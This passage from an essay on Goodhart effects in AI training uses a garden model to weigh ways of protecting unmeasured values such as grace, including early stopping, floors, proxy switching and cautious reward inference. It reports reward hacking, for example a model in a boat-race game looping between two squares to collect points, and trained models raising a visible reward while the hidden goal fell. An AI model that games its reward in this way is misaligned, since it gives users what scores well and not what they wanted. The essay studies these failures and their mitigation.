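Values cards also rely on people to report accurately what they attend to. Polanyi thought we often rely on details without being able to say which ones, so people may describe what they believe they notice rather than what they actually notice. Asking what someone attends to could distort the answer less than asking why they chose, because it stays closer to the experience, but this would need testing. The interviewer may also influence the answer. Edelman and colleagues criticize text-based methods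 because a long conversation with an AI can mix a person's own views with suggestions they merely accepted. A chatbot that drafts someone's values card creates the same risk.

Once a developer uses a card to score replies, it can fail in the same way as a rubric. The essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* warns that turning thick values into metrics can lose nuance and encourage mere performance of them. It suggests that pluralism gives some protection, because values with no fixed ranking can't be fully optimized. This is too hopeful if training still combines the values into a single score. As with the ratings of garden plans, that score will set how much of one value makes up for a loss of another, whether or not anyone chose the amount.

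| Approach | What people must be able to do | Most relevant evidence | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | Recognize good work | Trained writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 27% | The style doesn't suit the occasion, or later training undoes it |
| Trained judges | Notice the quality and compare by it | A story reward model matched screenwriters' choices 68% of the time | Verdicts are scarce and reflect one group's taste |
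| Written principles | Name the value | OpenAI's models follow its Spec better over time, though this is not a test of beauty | The word is vague, or nobody turns it into training data |
| Rubrics | Define the value by criteria | Scores on open-ended benchmarks rose by 5.2 points | Replies meet every criterion and miss the point |
| Values cards | Describe what they attend to | About 89% of 500 participants felt well represented | People can't say what they notice, or the interviewer influences them |

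## Ways to limit optimization when the value cannot be specified

Good examples, rubrics and values cards all put something about beauty into training. Developers who can't do that reliably can leave beauty out and limit how hard training pursues everything else. Neth's example shows how such limits could help. True utility is happiness ($x$) plus beauty ($y$), and the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ eventually forces a trade between them. Optimizing happiness alone from (3, 3) ends at (4.25, 0), which lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. Stopping before the trade begins would avoid that loss.

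### Stopping early

The ideal stopping point is about (3.58, 3), worth 6.58, where the spare capacity runs out and beauty is still intact. The happiness score keeps rising after that, so developers need another way to tell when to stop.

Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which developers build the best proxy they can and optimize it until things seem to be getting worse. Then they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. Someone has to be able to tell whether things are improving, but nobody has to measure beauty or say how much has changed. The method may never reach the best state, and it can cause a small loss if the first step is harmful.

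People may notice a decline too late. If they notice only once a sixth of the beauty is gone, optimization stops at about (3.84, 2.50), and true utility has dropped from 6.58 to 6.34. Some effects also take time to appear, as when a garden gets crowded only after the shrubs have grown. Neth points out that things can also get worse for unrelated reasons. Readers might tire of an assistant's letters because they have seen so many, even if the letters haven't changed. The opposite mistake seems just as likely, since a new model that is better at everything else could seem like an improvement even if it writes less gracefully.

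AI developers have an advantage over gardeners because they can save copies of a model during training and go back to an earlier one. They can also ask readers to compare letters from different copies without telling them which copy wrote each letter. This should reveal a slow decline better than memory does.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform that stops training runs automatically. In 60% of the preference-training runs, quality peaked partway through and then fell, while the rest stayed healthy. Stopping a run after two consecutive declines on an outside test caught 99% of the failing runs and wrongly ended 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 64.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based only on the training loss, the error that the training algorithm is designed to reduce, caught 38% of the failing runs.

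The researchers built the declines into their simulation, so these figures don't show how often real training goes wrong. They do suggest that a good stopping rule needs frequent information from outside the proxy. When the outside test ran after every 30% of training instead of every 15%, the rule saved almost no computing time. For grace, the outside test would probably be a panel of readers, and frequent panels are expensive.

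An option that takes less work is to use a detector for reward hacking, which is when a model exploits flaws in its reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) aims to both detect and reduce reward hacking, and developers could stop optimizing when the detector gives a warning. But a model can make a letter plainer without exploiting any flaw, and the detector might miss this.

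### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sense of better or worse with an estimate of how wrong the proxy could be. They treat the proxy and the true goal as directions and measure the angle between them. In the example, the proxy points toward happiness alone and true utility points equally toward happiness and beauty, so the angle is 45 degrees. If developers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they should stop when

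$$\frac{\text{gain in the proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \lVert R \rVert \sin\theta$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the proxy's steepest possible gain, here 1. With an angle of 45 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.71. While there is spare capacity, every unit of movement adds a full unit of happiness, so optimization continues. At (3.58, 3) it has to turn and follow the limit, and the gain per unit of movement drops to about 0.55. The rule stops it there, exactly where beauty would begin to fall.

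The guarantee depends on the estimated angle. If developers wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, optimization would continue to about (4.09, 1.58), worth 5.67. Nobody knows the angle for a real assistant's reward model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments of the true goal, so this method would also need good readers when applied to letters.

They tested the rule in many small simulated environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as further optimization would reduce reward for any goal within the allowed angle, even if the actual goal would have kept improving.

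Developers can also limit optimization after training. An assistant can write several drafts and send the one that a reward model scores highest, and the more drafts it writes, the more strongly it optimizes for the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reward hacking is inevitable in this kind of selection and offers a way to calibrate how strongly to optimize. Choosing among four drafts instead of four hundred would make the assistant less likely to send one that the reward model overrated. Developers would still need to learn from readers whether four is the right number.

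### Setting a floor

A floor is a level that optimization may not go below. If beauty must stay at 2 or more, optimizing happiness ends at (4, 2), which is worth 6, compared with 4.25 without the floor. Omitted features still fall to their minimum, as the theorem predicts, but that minimum is now much higher. Like the Sandford Principle for National Parks, a floor gives beauty priority in a conflict without requiring an exchange rate between beauty and other goods.

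The floor doesn't have to be exactly right. In the example, any floor from 2 to 4 gives a true utility of at least 6. A floor of 4 is too strict, since it leaves only 2 units of happiness, but people are still better off than with no floor.

Researchers have begun to build minimum standards into language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses satisficing, which means settling for "good enough" on some goals while maximizing others. As the model writes, the method maximizes one reward and requires the others to reach set thresholds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyzes training with similar minimums on scores from reward models learned from human comparisons.

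Someone therefore still has to judge beauty, but only well enough to tell whether it has reached the minimum. A reward model can do this for every reply, but it becomes a second proxy. If it overrates beauty by 1 unit, a minimum of 2 lets the true level fall to 1, and true utility ends at 5.17. Training also tends to find the replies that the reward model overrates, so the error may grow.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so a minimum score of 2 means nothing until developers tie it to a reference point. They could choose a letter that readers consider barely acceptable and require new letters to be at least as graceful. Readers would then only have to compare letters, which is much easier than defining grace.

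People can't read every letter produced in training, but they can check a sample. The best judges of whether a condolence letter meets the minimum are probably people who have received some, and the best judges of a garden plan are probably people who have spent time in a garden built from a similar one. The sample should come from tasks where the value matters, because if the minimum applies to an average over all tasks, an assistant could meet it with elegant birthday messages and still write lifeless condolence letters.

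Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the optimizer must keep every omitted feature unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the remaining features correctly. In the example, beauty would stay at 3 and optimization would end at (3.58, 3). They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system preserve a large and unknown set of features. The rule would also preserve omitted features that are already bad, so it would poorly serve someone who wants to replace an ugly garden.

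### Changing the proxy over time

Developers could instead change what they optimize as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the limited budget that increase uses. At (3.58, 3), another unit of budget adds 1.5 times as much utility when spent on beauty as when spent on happiness. Switching the proxy to beauty at this point trades about 0.26 units of happiness for 0.32 units of beauty and leads to (3.32, 3.32), the best feasible state, where the two sensitivities are equal.

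They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features leads to local improvement if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and people update the proxy before the world has changed too much. To guarantee the best state in general, they also require the optimizer to hold all other features constant while it trades the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one.

Neth objects that this assumes the missing measurements are available. Switching the proxy to beauty requires a way to measure beauty, and knowing when to switch requires knowing how much beauty contributes to true utility. Someone who had both would hardly need a proxy. Neth still accepts that changing proxies can sometimes help. He also mentions using several proxies at once, though all of them could miss the same feature.

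A rough version may be possible with less information. Deciding when to switch only requires readers to judge whether they would now prefer a slightly more graceful letter to a slightly more complete one. Developers need some measure of grace to train on, but a crude one might work for a short time. For example, they could spend one round of training using a rubric that penalizes stock phrases, then replace it before the assistant learns to satisfy it with odd phrases. OpenAI's repeated corrections to its models' style in 2026 were similar, though they mostly responded to faults users could name.

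### Treating the objective as uncertain

All these restraints assume that the system takes its proxy literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests building systems that treat the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive into lava.

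Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the situations they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(b\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,w^* \cdot \phi \mid \tilde{w}\,\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the weights the designer wrote down, and $w^*$ is the weights that express what the designer really wants. The list $\phi$ describes the features of the robot's behavior in the training environment, and $b$ is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. The robot infers from $\tilde{w}$ which values of $w^*$ could explain it. Because the training maps had no lava, a reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignores it. The robot can't tell which reward the designer meant, so it chooses the route with the best worst case.

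In simulations, this kept the robot away from lava far more often than literal optimization did. It helped even when the robot had no category for lava and relied on raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that covered only familiar kinds of terrain.

Suppose, similarly, that a designer wrote "maximize happiness" after seeing only gardens with a beauty of 3. The designer might care about beauty as much as happiness or not at all. A cautious system that considers both possibilities, and compares each plan with the gardens the designer saw, will stop at (3.58, 3). It won't reduce beauty, because the designer might care about it, or give up happiness for more beauty, because the designer might not. It therefore misses the slightly better garden at (3.32, 3.32). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same limitation in a robot that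 avoids everything unfamiliar, which will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect asking the designer questions to help.

Beauty raises two further problems. The system needs some representation of beauty, because the true goal has to be among the possibilities it considers. And if the designer had seen gardens that varied a lot in beauty and still rewarded only happiness, the system would infer that beauty doesn't matter. This is a realistic danger for an assistant, because developers see graceful and clumsy letters all the time and still leave grace out of their guidelines.

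*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related kind of caution to language models. During training, its method gives less weight to replies when the reward model can't reliably judge whether they are better or worse than average. This prevented reward hacking and improved true reward in the paper's tests. The method may do less to protect grace, because a reward model that never learned to detect grace could consistently leave it out of judgments that still count as reliable.

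### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Another source of evidence is what people have already done. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that enters a room where someone has lived for a while and finds an unbroken vase in the middle. Most careless ways of moving around would have broken it, so the resident probably cares about it. Their method simulates the possible pasts and looks for the preferences that best explain the present:

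$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

where $s_0$ is the state the robot finds and $\theta$ is the resident's preferences.

The robot learned to walk around the vase although its instructions didn't mention it. When it found apples in a basket near some trees, it inferred that the resident wanted apples picked. In another test, a toy train was running and one of its two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that it should use the remaining battery to keep the train running, whereas methods that penalize any change treated using the battery as harmful.

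This approach seems well suited to gardens. If someone has kept the grass around a bench clear for thirty years, when shrubs would have filled the space within five, that is good evidence that they value the open space. A planning assistant could learn this without asking anyone to define tranquility.

But the method finds only preferences that people have acted on. When the robot knew where the resident had started, and the vase was far from any path the resident would have taken, it inferred nothing about the vase and broke it. Shah and colleagues also give the example of oxygen, which people want in the air although they did nothing to put it there. Much tranquility also exists without anyone having acted to create it. A remote valley may be quiet only because nobody had a reason to build a road there, so its quiet is little evidence that anyone wants it. The speed limit on Windermere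 is better evidence that people want quiet, because they gave up water-skiing to get it.

The method also assumed that the robot had an accurate model of its small world and a list of relevant features. Someone still had to choose how much weight the inferred preferences got when they were added to the robot's instructions, which again meant deciding how much beauty counts relative to everything else.

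Language models may need less help because they already contain a lot of information about what people tend to want. *PREDICT* (2024) had a model infer a user's preferences from examples, break them into parts and check each part against further examples. On a writing task, it did 41% better than an earlier method. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) sets a harder task, in which a household agent watches unlabeled demonstrations, then gets a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" and has to work out how this person would want it done. Each demonstration may show several habits at once, so the agent can't tell from any single one which preference matters.

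Inferring what people want is also not enough if training then rewards something else. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on small text-based games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In a boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should complete laps without being told to, while GPT-5-mini instead went back and forth between two squares to collect points. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes fell. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently. Still, an assistant that understands what makes a condolence letter graceful could stop writing graceful ones if training rewards only completeness.

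### Leaving the choice to users

Developers can also let users decide how much beauty is worth. An assistant could offer a pared-down letter and a fuller one, or a setting that favors grace over completeness. This suits values that differ between people, and it fits Nguyen's point that people need to adjust aesthetic values to themselves. If two letters are on a par, as Chang would say, the user can choose between them for reasons that no rater could know. A setting also limits the damage from a bad default, because anyone who dislikes it can change it.

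Letting users choose a style works only if the options are good. If training has already made graceful letters very unlikely, a "graceful" setting may just add flowery adjectives. Developers would have to preserve several styles during training, perhaps with a minimum probability for each. Someone who has only seen generic letters may also not know what they are missing and never look for the setting. Choosing also takes time, which a person in mourning may not want to spend on an assistant's options.

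Individual choice protects shared goods much less well than private ones. Suppose ten neighbors each ask an assistant for a garden plan, and each can add a fountain with a noisy pump. A fountain raises its owner's happiness by 0.5 units, but its noise lowers the happiness of each of the other nine households by 0.1. Every household is better off adding one, whatever the others do. But if all ten do, each gains 0.5 from its own fountain and loses 0.9 from the others, so every household ends up 0.4 units worse off than if there were no fountains, even though the assistant gave each one what it chose.

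In economic theory, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, voluntary trade is guaranteed to produce an efficient result only under strict conditions, one of which is that people can also trade the effects on third parties. The neighbors could agree on quieter pumps, but someone would have to organize the agreement, and an assistant that talks to each of them separately won't do that unless its developers have planned for it. Variety in writing is also partly a shared good. Each person may be happy with a letter in the most popular style, even if everyone would prefer that letters didn't all sound the same.

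A council can protect a minimum level of quiet by setting a noise limit for everyone. An assistant could support such rules by mentioning, when it suggests a fountain, that the sound might bother the neighbors. Users would still decide whether to install one.

### The cost in helpfulness

If happiness stands for measurable helpfulness, the example shows how much each restraint reduces it from the 4.25 reached by full optimization.

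| Restraint | Final state | Helpfulness given up | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.25, 0) | 0 | 4.25 |
| Floor of 2 | (4.00, 2.00) | 0.25 | 6.00 |
| Stopping late, with a sixth of the beauty gone | (3.84, 2.50) | 0.41 | 6.34 |
| Stopping on time, or cautious planning | (3.58, 3.00) | 0.66 | 6.58 |
| Changing the proxy at the right moment | (3.32, 3.32) | 0.93 | 6.64 |

Under the curved limit, a floor of 2 reduces helpfulness by only 6%, because the last gains in helpfulness are the hardest to get. Under the straight-line limit $x + y \le 6.64$, the same floor would reduce helpfulness by 30% and leave true utility unchanged. Nobody has measured the shape of this trade-off for a real assistant, but developers could estimate it by training several versions with different floors and having users and trained readers judge each one.

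How much the lost helpfulness matters also depends on the task. Stopping at (3.58, 3) gives up about 16% of the helpfulness, with no benefit in return for a recipe conversion. For a condolence letter, it may mean leaving out a third offer of help, which few readers would miss. But omitting the date of the memorial to preserve the letter's shape would go too far. It therefore makes sense to restrain optimization most where the value matters most, and to set floors for both essential information and grace.
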